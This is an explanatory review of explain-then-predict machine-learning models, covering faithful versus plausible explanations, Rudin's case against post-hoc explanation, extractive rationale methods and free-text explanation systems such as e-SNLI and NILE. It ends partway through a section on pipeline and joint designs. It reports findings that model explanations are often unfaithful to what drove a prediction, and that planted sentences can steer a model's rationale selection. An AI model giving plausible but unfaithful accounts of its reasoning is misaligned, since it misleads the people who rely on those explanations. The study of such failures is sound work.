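# Explain-then-predict models: how they work, whether their explanations are faithful, and their use in high-stakes risk assessment

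## What does it mean for a model to explain first and predict second?

An explain-then-predict model is a machine-learning model that first produces an explanation and then computes its prediction from that explanation. The explanation may be a few phrases picked out of a document, a newly written sentence or a list of named factors. More commonly, a model makes its prediction first, and a separate procedure then looks for reasons that could account for it. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, developed the explain-first approach in the 2010s. The order matters most where a prediction can lead to someone being denied a loan or their freedom, because that person has an interest in what the prediction depended on as well as how often such predictions are right.

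Many of these predictions are risk assessments, meaning estimates of the chance of a bad outcome for a person or case, such as default, illness or rearrest. Take an invented loan file that reads, in full:

> Two missed payments last year. Card balances at 92% of their limits. Same employer for nine years.

A lender's model takes in the whole file and returns a 0.80 chance of default.

The 0.80 estimates the applicant's own risk, the chance that this person will stop paying. Banks and their supervisors also speak of model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. If only 40 of every 100 applicants with files like this one went on to default, the model would be wrong by a factor of two, and a lender who trusted it would refuse people based on a false estimate. If the estimate were right for small personal loans but a manager applied it to mortgages,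 that would be misuse. An applicant wants to know what in the file raised the estimate, while someone who checks models for a bank might worry that the estimate depends on a pattern that held only in last year's data.

### Three arrangements

Let x stand for the input (here the loan file), z for the explanation and y for the prediction. The notation p(y | x) means the probability of y given x, and the sign ∼ means that the model draws its output from that distribution. Prediction and explanation can then fit together in three ways:

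- Predict then explain: y ∼ p(y | x), then z ∼ p(z | x, y).
- Do both jointly: (z, y) ∼ p(z, y | x).
- Explain then predict: z ∼ p(z | x), then y ∼ p(y | z).

A model that predicts first produces the 0.80 before any explanation, so turning off the explainer would not change the number. The explanation in *predict then explain* is therefore post-hoc, meaning that it comes after the prediction and plays no part in making it, and *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) classes it that way. A joint model is a single network that learns to output both the explanation and the prediction. Its formula, p(z, y | x), allows either to come first, because the chain rule of probability lets it be written as p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) or as p(y | x) × p(z | x, y).

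The first of those products closely resembles explain-then-predict, except that its second step also uses x. Authors disagree about whether the name still applies in that case. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the second step of explain-then-predict as p(y | x, z), so the predictor receives both the file and the explanation. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reserves the name for models that predict from the explanation alone, and classes models that use both as joint models. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, trace the name to the 2018 paper that introduced e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with written explanations, and treat "chain of thought" as a later term for the same order. A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a language model writes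 before its final answer. The model still has access to the original question when it answers.

The disagreement affects what information the predictor can use. If it receives only z, then p(y | x) is the sum of p(z | x) × p(y | z) over all possible explanations z. The file can affect the prediction only through the explanation, so two files with the same explanation must get the same prediction. If z is "Two missed payments last year", the predictor has no access to the card balances or the nine years with one employer, and its estimate may well differ from 0.80.

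If the predictor also receives x, this constraint disappears. p(y | x, z) can then equal p(y | x) for every z, which means the explanation has no effect on the prediction. The predictor could reach 0.80 from the card balances even though the explanation is about missed payments. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, raise this concern about joint models, which may not use their own explanations when they predict. The strict form prevents this, but the part that writes z still receives the whole file, so the strict form may not be enough to make explanations trustworthy.

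### What the explanation can be made of

An extractive explanation is a subset of the input. For the loan file, it might be the first two sentences, copied word for word. A free-text explanation is newly written: "The applicant has recently fallen behind and has almost no spare credit, so a further debt would probably go unpaid." Free text can contain information that was never in the input, as Sun points out, and the forecast about a further debt is an example. Researchers often call either kind of explanation a rationale. Reasoning traces are also free text. Their original purpose, Sun notes, was to make models more accurate on multi-step problems, and they were used to explain answers only later.

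Factor-based explanations consist of named variables and their values, such as "missed payments: 2; card use: above 90%; time in job: over five years". They resemble the points tables that doctors and parole boards have used for decades. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reproduces one that an algorithm built to predict rearrest within three years of release. Its entries include one point for two or more prior arrests, one point for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and minus one point for being 40 or over. Anyone can add up the points themselves. A total of 1 corresponds to a 50.0% risk and a total of 2 to 73.1%.

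Extracts are easier for an outsider to test than free-text explanations. The tester can delete the extract from the file, or delete everything else, and run the model again. This doesn't work for a free-text explanation, which was never part of the input. However, extracts give less information. The extract "Same employer for nine years" does not show whether the long job raised or lowered the estimate, while a sentence of free text can.

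### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Explanations often meet one of these standards but not the other. For a model that assesses loans, an explanation is faithful if it matches what the prediction actually depended on.

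Suppose the 0.80 came almost entirely from the card balances. The lender has also trained a text generator on thousands of notes by loan officers, who usually cite missed payments, and it produces "Refused because of two missed payments last year". This is true of the file and highly plausible, because a loan officer might write it, but it is wrong about why the model gave that score. An applicant who believes it will pay every bill on time for a year, leave the card balances where they are, and get much the same score again. Jacovi and Goldberg use this design, a post-hoc generator that learns from human explanations, as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. They also describe a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst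 case in that setting.

Zhao and Daumé had GPT-4 explain why a hotel review was truthful, and also why the same review was deceptive. Both explanations relied on the same evidence, that the review used "a lot of positive language", and either would seem plausible on its own. But an explanation that supports both answers equally well can hardly be the reason for one of them. Zhao and Daumé then measured how far an explanation shifts a model's odds towards the answer it is meant to support and away from the opposite one. For three smaller models, on hotel and product reviews, 62% to 86% of explanations failed this test of consistency. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rate may not hold for current ones, and passing the test would not prove that an explanation is faithful.

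Asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore does not measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it must leave something out, and on some input the omission will be apparent. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing this by whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

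Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model's prediction does not establish what causes an applicant's risk. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, observe that accuracy checks compare a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness checks compare the explanation with the model, but neither compares how the model works with how the world works. They are writing about scientific research, but the point also applies to lending. A faithful explanation that the model based its prediction of 0.80 on card balances does not show that high balances cause people to default.

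### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. It criticizes the practice of explaining a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret, with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" in some cases, because if the simpler model matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. If the two models agree 90% of the time, then 10% of the explanations are incorrect, and a person facing a decision cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

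Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so a model that matches another's outputs may not explain how the other works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never does.

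Some of Rudin's objections concern what this report calls model risk. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. Adding a second model to explain the first gives troubleshooters two models to check. Rudin recommends using interpretable models instead, such as points tables and short lists of rules, which provide their own explanations. She rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences performed about as well as COMPAS. She also raises the possibility of banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

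How much accuracy an interpretable model loses seems to vary with the case. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Black boxes averaged 0.917, and an interpretable model that adds up the effect of each feature reached 0.900. In a study of kidney allocation, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) found that interpretable rules did essentially as well as a black box in the more certain cases, and that most of their extra error came from the less certain ones. These results broadly support Rudin, but they also mean that the loss of accuracy can fall on the people whose cases are hardest.

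The main reply to Rudin comes from the philosophy of science. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that post-hoc explanations compute something different from the black box and sometimes disagree with it, but he argues that they can still give real understanding. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, yet students learn from it why objects fall. Fleisher thinks post-hoc methods work the same way, as simplified models of the black box. His main example is LIME, which makes many small changes to an input such as a loan application, records how the black box responds, and fits a simple linear model to the responses. LIME once revealed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise notes that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

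There is some evidence that approximate explanations help in practice. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which radiologists working with a black-box model identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw highlights on the image as well as the model's predictions, rather than the predictions alone. It cites another in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. It also acknowledges studies in which explanations made the joint performance of people and models worse. Better decisions do not establish that an explanation is faithful, as the imaginary system with the punctuation marks shows. The ability to predict the model's responses is more relevant to faithfulness.

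Selbæk and Hammer measured the error by rebuilding a predictor from only the output of SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the input features. On new data, the rebuilt predictor reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black box's scores. The figure for LIME was 54%. An 80% match can be very useful to a developer checking whether a model relies on snow in the background, but it is less useful to a refused applicant. On Fleisher's own account, a lender that tells someone low income was the reason, when something else drove the decision, has failed to give the explanation it owed. Idealisation therefore supports using post-hoc methods to learn about a model in general, but gives much weaker support for using them to tell one person the actual reason for a decision.

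### A middle course

Explaining first looks appealing here because the explanation is a stage in the computation rather than the output of a second model imitating the first. The parts can still be neural networks, which matters for free text such as case notes, where it is hard to know in advance what a points table should count. The idea is older than Rudin's article. In 2016, Lei and colleagues built a model that selects part of the input and passes only that part to the predictor, as described in Oana-Maria Camburu's thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Rudin's argument supplied a strong reason to want this design for high-stakes decisions. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists several projects that fed written explanations into the final predictor to make the explanations more faithful.

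Explain-then-predict models fall short of what Rudin asks for. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) classifies them as "explainable by design" and distinguishes them from interpretable models. A short rule list explains each prediction and also shows how the whole model works, whereas an explain-then-predict model explains only the case at hand. A loan officer could read the two sentences the model picked from a file and still not know why it picked them or how it turned them into a score. Some researchers nonetheless describe these models as faithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg would want that claim checked. Attention weights, the numbers a neural network uses to weigh parts of its input, were also treated as a built-in explanation until studies in 2019 cast doubt on them.

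## How does a model that predicts from selected words work?

Most extractive models follow the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). One neural network, the selector, picks out a few words from the text, and a second, the predictor, receives only those words. (Lei and colleagues call them the generator and the encoder.) The training texts are labelled with their correct answers but not with which words are important, so the selector learns which words to pick from how well the predictor does with them.

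The experiments described here date mostly from 2016 to 2022 and used networks far smaller than current language models. Their accuracy figures are out of date, but newer extractive models still have the same two parts.

### The selector and the predictor

The selector chooses words with a mask z, a list with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. The loan file has 17 words, so there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible masks. The mask for "Two missed payments" is three 1s followed by fourteen 0s.

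During training the selector gives each word a probability of being kept, and the computer draws masks at random from those probabilities. In the simpler of two versions the draws are independent once the text is fixed:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x) × … × p(z₁₇ | x)

Each probability comes from a network that reads the text in both directions, so the chance of keeping "missed" depends on the words around it. But the selector then draws each word independently, so keeping "missed" doesn't make it more likely to keep "payments", and picking a word once doesn't make it less likely to pick the same word elsewhere. The other version makes each choice depend on the earlier ones, p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), so it can favour phrases.

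### The cost of a selection

Let ŷ be the prediction from the selected words and y the true outcome, with 1 for an applicant who defaulted and 0 for one who did not. Training aims to minimise

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches)

A switch is a change from unselected to selected text or back. The squared error pushes the model toward accurate predictions, the penalty per selected word keeps the rationale short, and the penalty per switch encourages selecting phrases rather than scattered words.

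Suppose the applicant defaulted, and set λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02. The text before the first word counts as unselected, so "Two missed payments" has two switches. Suppose also that 30% of all applicants default and the predictor returns 0.30 when it receives no words.

| Selected words | Prediction | Squared error | Charge for words | Charge for switches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two missed payments" | 0.76 | 0.0576 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.1276 |
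| "missed", "balances", "92%" | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| The whole file | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

The model selects the phrase even though the three scattered words give a better prediction, because the extra penalty for their six switches outweighs the gain in accuracy. A refused applicant would therefore read about missed payments and nothing about card balances, partly because three neighbouring words incur a smaller penalty. The 0.76 does come from those three words, but the model selects them because of the penalties as well as the evidence.

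The result is sensitive to the two λs. With both at zero, selecting the whole file gives a total loss of 0.04, lower than selecting the phrase, so there is no reason to leave anything out. With both ten times larger, the phrase gives a total loss of 0.7576, and selecting nothing gives the lowest. On beer reviews averaging 145 words, Lei and colleagues used λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

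### Training by sampling

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is straightforward for the predictor because, once a mask is fixed, the loss varies smoothly with the predictor's parameters. The selector is harder to train because a mask contains only 0s and 1s. A tiny change in one of the selector's parameters usually leaves the drawn mask unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either and there is no gradient to use.

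Lei and colleagues therefore minimise the expected cost, the average over all masks weighted by their probabilities. Write θ for the selector's parameters. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so

∂E[cost]/∂θ = Σ cost(z) × ∂p(z | x)/∂θ

where the sum runs over every possible mask. For a review of 145 words that is more than 10⁴³ masks. The way round this uses a fact from calculus, that ∂log p/∂θ equals ∂p/∂θ divided by p. Replacing ∂p/∂θ with p × ∂log p/∂θ gives

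∂E[cost]/∂θ = Σ p(z | x) × cost(z) × ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ = E[cost(z) × ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ]

The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so it can be estimated from a few draws. This is an instance of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992.

The gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the selector keeps "payments" with probability 0.5, and θ is the parameter that sets the log-odds of keeping it. Then ∂log p/∂θ is 0.5 when a mask keeps the word and −0.5 when it drops it. Drawing "Two missed payments" gives an estimate of 0.1276 × 0.5 = 0.0638. Drawing the three scattered words, which leave out "payments", gives 0.19 × (−0.5) = −0.095. The average of the two is −0.0156. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the average correctly makes "payments" more likely, since the mask with the lower loss contains it. But a training step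 that drew only that mask would make the word less likely, and would change θ by about four times as much.

One remedy is to subtract a typical cost, say 0.16, from each sampled cost. This does not change the expected gradient, but the two estimates become −0.0162 and −0.0150, which agree. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques as a possible refinement of their method.

### Results on beer reviews

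The main test used reviews from BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. Annotators had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect in about 1,000 reviews. Lei and colleagues trained a model for each aspect and measured precision, the share of selected words that fell in sentences about that aspect. The version with coordinated choices reached 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A model that picked the words with the highest attention weights reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% while selecting a similar share of the text, 7% to 14%. The version with independent choices did nearly as well as the coordinated one, at 94.8%, 93.8% and 79.3%.

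These are good results for a model that never saw a marked sentence, but Lei and colleagues chose training data that made the task easier. Ratings of different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together, so praise for its taste also predicts its score for appearance. They trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews selected to weaken that correlation, because it could confuse the model. A lender's files would have the same problem if people who miss payments also tend to have high card balances. A selector might then pick either one as a stand-in for the other. Precision would not show whether this had happened, because it measures agreement with annotators about which text is relevant.

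A second experiment, on finding similar questions on a technical forum, suggests that dropping text can sometimes help. The model scored 54.6 on a measure of ranking quality using about 12% of the words in a question, compared with 53.0 for the full body. The question titles, which people had written as summaries, scored 60.0.

### Masks that gradients can pass through

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, removed the need for REINFORCE by changing how the masks are drawn. Their selector gives each word two positive numbers, a and b, instead of a probability. The computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

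k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

It then stretches k to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and sets anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives a mask value of 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.575 and u = 0.9 gives 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0 and 21% give exactly 1. All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on the selector. For a given u, the mask value varies smoothly with a and b except at the two cut-off points, so ordinary gradients can pass through it.

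Their other change was to set the λs automatically. With the older method, a user has to try different values until the model selects the right amount of text. Bastings and colleagues could calculate the expected number of selected words exactly, so they let the user choose a target, such as 13% of the text, and the training procedure adjusted the λs until the model met it. On the beer reviews, their precision was 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8%, with the largest gain on palate. On single sentences from film reviews, sorted into five grades of sentiment, their model was 45.8% accurate using around 40% of the text. A REINFORCE model reached 42.2%, and a model with the full text reached 47.4%.

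A drawback is that some words are only partly selected. A word with a mask value of 0.575 reaches the predictor at reduced strength, but any word with a value above zero counts as selected in the precision figures. If all selected words were highlighted the same way, a loan officer could not tell a word at full strength from one that the model had nearly dropped.

### Training the two parts separately

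Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that joint training often failed altogether. The models of both Lei and Bastings tended to degenerate and select either the complete text or none of it. Jain and colleagues' alternative, called FRESH, breaks the work into three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full text, and use it only to score how important each word is. The scores can come from attention weights, from gradients or from a post-hoc method such as LIME.
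2. Turn the scores into a rationale by a fixed rule, such as keeping the top 20% of words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage of that length. A trained extractor can also do this step.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the rationales alone.

The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the final classifier receives only the extract. The choice of extract can still carry information from the rest of the text.

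The table below compares FRESH with Lei and colleagues' joint training. All the models use versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Brackets show the lowest and highest scores over five runs that differed only in their random starting points.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
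|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| Topics of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Findings of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

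The ranges matter as much as the averages, because a bank that retrained a jointly trained model on the same data could, by chance, get a score of 0.47 or 0.84. The comparison somewhat favours FRESH, because each figure is the best of several variants and FRESH had more variants. Jain and colleagues also cut the rival models' rationales to a fixed length at test time, which may have lowered their scores. Bastings and colleagues' method did worse than FRESH on all four tasks for which Jain and colleagues report its score.

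Predicting from selected words lowers the score most on short texts. The single sentences average 17 words, the same as the loan file, so keeping 20% of the words leaves three or four. On these sentences, FRESH scores 0.09 below the full-text model. The film reviews run to hundreds of words and repeat their verdict, and FRESH scores only 0.01 lower on them.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to make the predictions from the extracts. People judged film reviews correctly 92% of the time from FRESH's unbroken passages and 84% of the time from passages chosen at random, so most of that success is due to how easy the reviews are. On reading comprehension, the figures were 69% for FRESH, 65% for random passages and 87% for passages chosen by humans.

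### Learning from human rationales

None of these methods needs people to mark which passages matter, but where such markings already exist, they could make training easier. Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, noted that earlier models either ignored the markings or learned from them without regard to the prediction task. Their model, ExPred, learns from the markings and the prediction task together.

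In ExPred's first stage, a BERT network with two outputs predicts the answer from the full text and estimates for each word whether a human would mark it. The training loss is the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the markings, with λ between 2 and 20 depending on the dataset. This encourages the network to find words that people would mark and that help with the task. In the second stage, a separate BERT network learns to predict from the selected words alone, with a full stop in place of every dropped word. The full stops preserve the layout of the text, but they also reveal where each selected word stood. This second network is trained only on examples that the first stage got right. The first-stage prediction is not used in the final answer.

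The closest competing model also used two BERT networks, but its predictor was trained on human rationales and then received machine-made ones at test time. ExPred scored higher on all three tasks, with 0.915 against 0.860 on film reviews, 0.894 against 0.877 on fact-checking and 0.698 against 0.633 on reading comprehension. A model given the full text scored 0.894, 0.916 and 0.708, so ExPred did better on film reviews and slightly worse on the other two tasks. The overlap between ExPred's selections and human markings ranged from 0.348 on film reviews to 0.837 on fact-checking, where 1 is a perfect match. On film reviews, ExPred selected 86 words on average, while people marked 241.

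Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) argue in *Why do you think that?* that rationales learned without human markings are more trustworthy, because the model then selects text only for its usefulness to the prediction. In their method, one network predicts from each sentence of a document separately, and the most confident prediction is used. Trained without human markings, it scored 90.1 on fact-checking, against 90.2 for a model that used the full text. Adding the markings barely changed that score but raised agreement with human rationales from 79.7 to 91.9.

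On film reviews, the version without markings scored 53.3, against 90.1 for the full-text model. Glockner and colleagues attribute this mainly to reviews that contain evidence on both sides. In the loan file, too, the first two sentences count against the applicant and the third counts in their favour. A model that bases its answer on one sentence cannot weigh the two sides against each other.

### Does selection protect against misleading text?

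A predictor that receives only selected words should be able to ignore irrelevant or planted text, provided the selector leaves it out. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a sentence to each input without changing the correct answer. Random words and sentences from Wikipedia lowered each model's scores by only one or two points. Sentences written to resemble the task, such as "The tea looks horrible" added to a favourable beer review, lowered scores much more.

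On beer reviews, this reduced a full-text model's accuracy from 93.8% to 59.5%, while one extractive model fell only from 95.4% to 89.7%. On hotel reviews, however, the full-text model fell by 20 points and the two extractive models by 35 and 43. Chen and colleagues traced these larger drops to the selector. One model had learned to select words about cleanliness, and when they added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to a review, it selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. When the rationale includes the planted word, the predictor has less of the original review to outweigh it.

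Extractive models had smaller falls than the full-text model on four of the five tasks, but a model that falls less can still end lower if it started lower. On one question-answering task, an extractive model fell 20.6 points to 56.5, while the full-text model fell 28.1 points to 59.1. The extractive model's fall depended heavily on the position of the misleading sentence. Its score dropped from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence was at the end of the passage, and to 40.9 when it was at the beginning.

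Models trained on human rationales selected more of the relevant text but also more of the planted text, and their scores fell further under attack on all three tasks where Chen and colleagues could make the comparison. They got better results by inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalising the selector for choosing them. On fact-checking, this raised one model's accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text.

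For a lender, the hotel result is more worrying. An applicant who can write part of their own file could add "My brother has never missed a payment", and a selector trained to look for payment history may well select it. A loan officer could then see that sentence among the highlighted words. But a later study, *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024), found that added text can also change the selected words without changing the prediction, which a bank that monitored only the scores would miss. Training models to keep their predictions steady under attack did not make their selections much steadier.

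### Extractive methods since 2023

Recent work has mostly sought better ways to train the selector. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) still make a hard choice of the highest-scoring words, and they estimate the gradient by comparing the selections before and after a small shift in the scores. During training, they also test whether the selected words are enough for the prediction and whether removing them harms it. They train the predictor on full texts as well as extracts, which relaxes the strict separation in Lei and colleagues' design.

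*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) applies gradient-based training of the whole model to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), a method for distilling rationales, uses straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. The predictor receives a mask of exact 0s and 1s, so each word is either selected or not, but training calculates gradients as if the mask were smooth. The method penalizes selections that miss a target length instead of applying a fixed penalty per word.

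Better training can address only part of the accuracy problem. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini describe models that select and then predict as generally less accurate, because discrete choices are hard to optimise and the predictor receives only part of the input. New gradient methods help with the optimisation, but the predictor still lacks whatever the selector left out, such as nine years of steady employment. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) preserves accuracy by training a classifier on full texts and only afterwards searching for a short, sufficient extract, but this makes the extract a post-hoc explanation.

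## How does a model that writes its explanation before its prediction work?

An extractive rationale can only repeat text from the file, but a written explanation can also show how two bad signs weigh against one good one: "Nine years with one employer does not make up for two missed payments and nearly full credit cards." To train a network to write sentences like this, researchers needed many examples of people explaining answers. A large collection appeared in 2018, for a task about everyday scenes rather than risk.

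### The e-SNLI experiments

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written explanations to an existing set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether, given the first sentence, the second must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true or false (neutral). For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and one annotator explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

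Paid online workers received each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The instructions were to write explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." A model that explains before it predicts therefore learns from explanations written by people who already knew the label.

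Camburu and colleagues built two kinds of system. In the predict-first system, a classifier picks the label and a text generator then writes an explanation, starting from that label. Training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = α × (loss on the label) + (1 − α) × (loss on the explanation)

The explain-first system has two networks that are trained separately. The first writes an explanation from a pair of sentences, and the second predicts the label from that explanation alone, which makes this the strict form of explain-then-predict.

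| System | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain first, without attention | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by a little over two points but produced much better explanations. The researchers graded explanations by hand for the first 100 test pairs. For the predict-first system, the percentage is out of the 80 pairs it labelled correctly.

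The order of the steps probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Camburu and colleagues tuned the predict-first system for label accuracy and the explain-first systems for text quality. The best system also used attention weights, which the predict-first system did not, so the 49.8% is a fairer comparison than the 64.27%.

### What the wording gives away

The strict form works only if each explanation points to one label, and some explanations fit more than one. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". To find out how often an explanation alone identifies the label, Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the human explanations without the sentences. It predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time.

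This figure means that the second step adds few errors, so nearly all of the system's errors must come from the network that writes the explanations. But the figure is also suspiciously high. A classifier that never receives the sentences cannot check whether an explanation is true of them, and may be relying on its phrasing. Workers tended to write "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs and "… implies …" for entailment. Camburu and colleagues had new explanations written for the 11% that were closest to fixed templates, but this did not remove every such pattern.

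In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue that the way the first network is trained undermines the whole design. It learns to write explanations of the correct label, so it has to work out the label before it can write. The second network then only has to recognise the label from the explanation's phrasing. On this view, the explanation is close to post-hoc, even though it comes before the prediction. This is a form of label leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer through something other than its stated reasons.

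Suppose loan officers begin their notes on risky files with "Despite" and those on safe files with "Although". A generator trained on those notes might write "Despite nine years with one employer, the applicant has missed two payments." A predictor could produce a score of 0.80 from the first word alone, and the score would stay the same if any other reason replaced the missed payments.

Camburu and colleagues, however, found evidence that shallow cues help much less in writing a correct explanation than in guessing a label. They trained two networks on only the second sentence of each pair, which should make the task impossible. The network that predicted labels still got 66 of 100 right by using words that tend to appear with one label. The network that wrote explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. This is a good reason to value correct explanations, but it doesn't show whether the predictor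 uses their content.

### One explanation for every possible answer

Kumar and Talukdar's solution was to generate an explanation for every label. Their system has three text generators, each trained on human explanations for one label. For each pair of sentences, every generator writes an explanation supporting its label, and another network then chooses among the three. The phrasing no longer reveals the answer, because all three kinds are always present. A lender's version would write one explanation of why the applicant will default and another of why the applicant will repay.

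When the network that predicted the label received only the explanations, the best version reached 88.11% accuracy. An explain-first system like Camburu's, rebuilt with the same newer components, reached 86.22%, and an ordinary classifier with access to the sentences reached 91.49%.

Giving the deciding network the sentences as well as the explanations raised accuracy to about 91%, but the network could then make its predictions without using the explanations. When Kumar and Talukdar erased every explanation at test time in one version, accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.2%. This is almost exactly the case where p(y | x, z) equals p(y | x), meaning that the explanation z has no effect on the prediction.

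A second version scored each explanation separately, alongside the sentences. It could not ignore the explanations entirely, since without them all three labels would get the same score. But when Kumar and Talukdar swapped each explanation for a random one of the same type from another pair, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. The network apparently used each explanation's phrasing to identify the label, then scored that label from the sentences.

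Kumar and Talukdar fixed this by adding mismatched explanations to the training data and teaching the network to score them lower. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% on normal inputs but dropped to 35.3% with swapped explanations, about chance level for three labels. The network now responds to whether an explanation fits the sentences, although it may only detect whether both mention the same people and objects. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other shortcuts could remain.

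They also tested the systems on more varied English than the image captions used to build the training data. The rebuilt explain-first system got 56% of labels right, the best explanations-only version of their own system 61%, and the ordinary classifier 79%. The rebuilt system trailed the classifier by 23 points, compared with about 5 on text like its training data. A bank that moved such a model from personal loans to mortgages could see a similar drop.

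### Two networks or one

Writing a case for every answer is practical with two or three labels, but less practical when each question has its own set of answers. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) compared two simpler designs on commonsense questions and on e-SNLI. The first was a pipeline in which one network writes the explanation and then a second network predicts the label. The second was a joint model that writes the label and then the explanation. All the networks were versions of the T5 language model with 220 million parameters.

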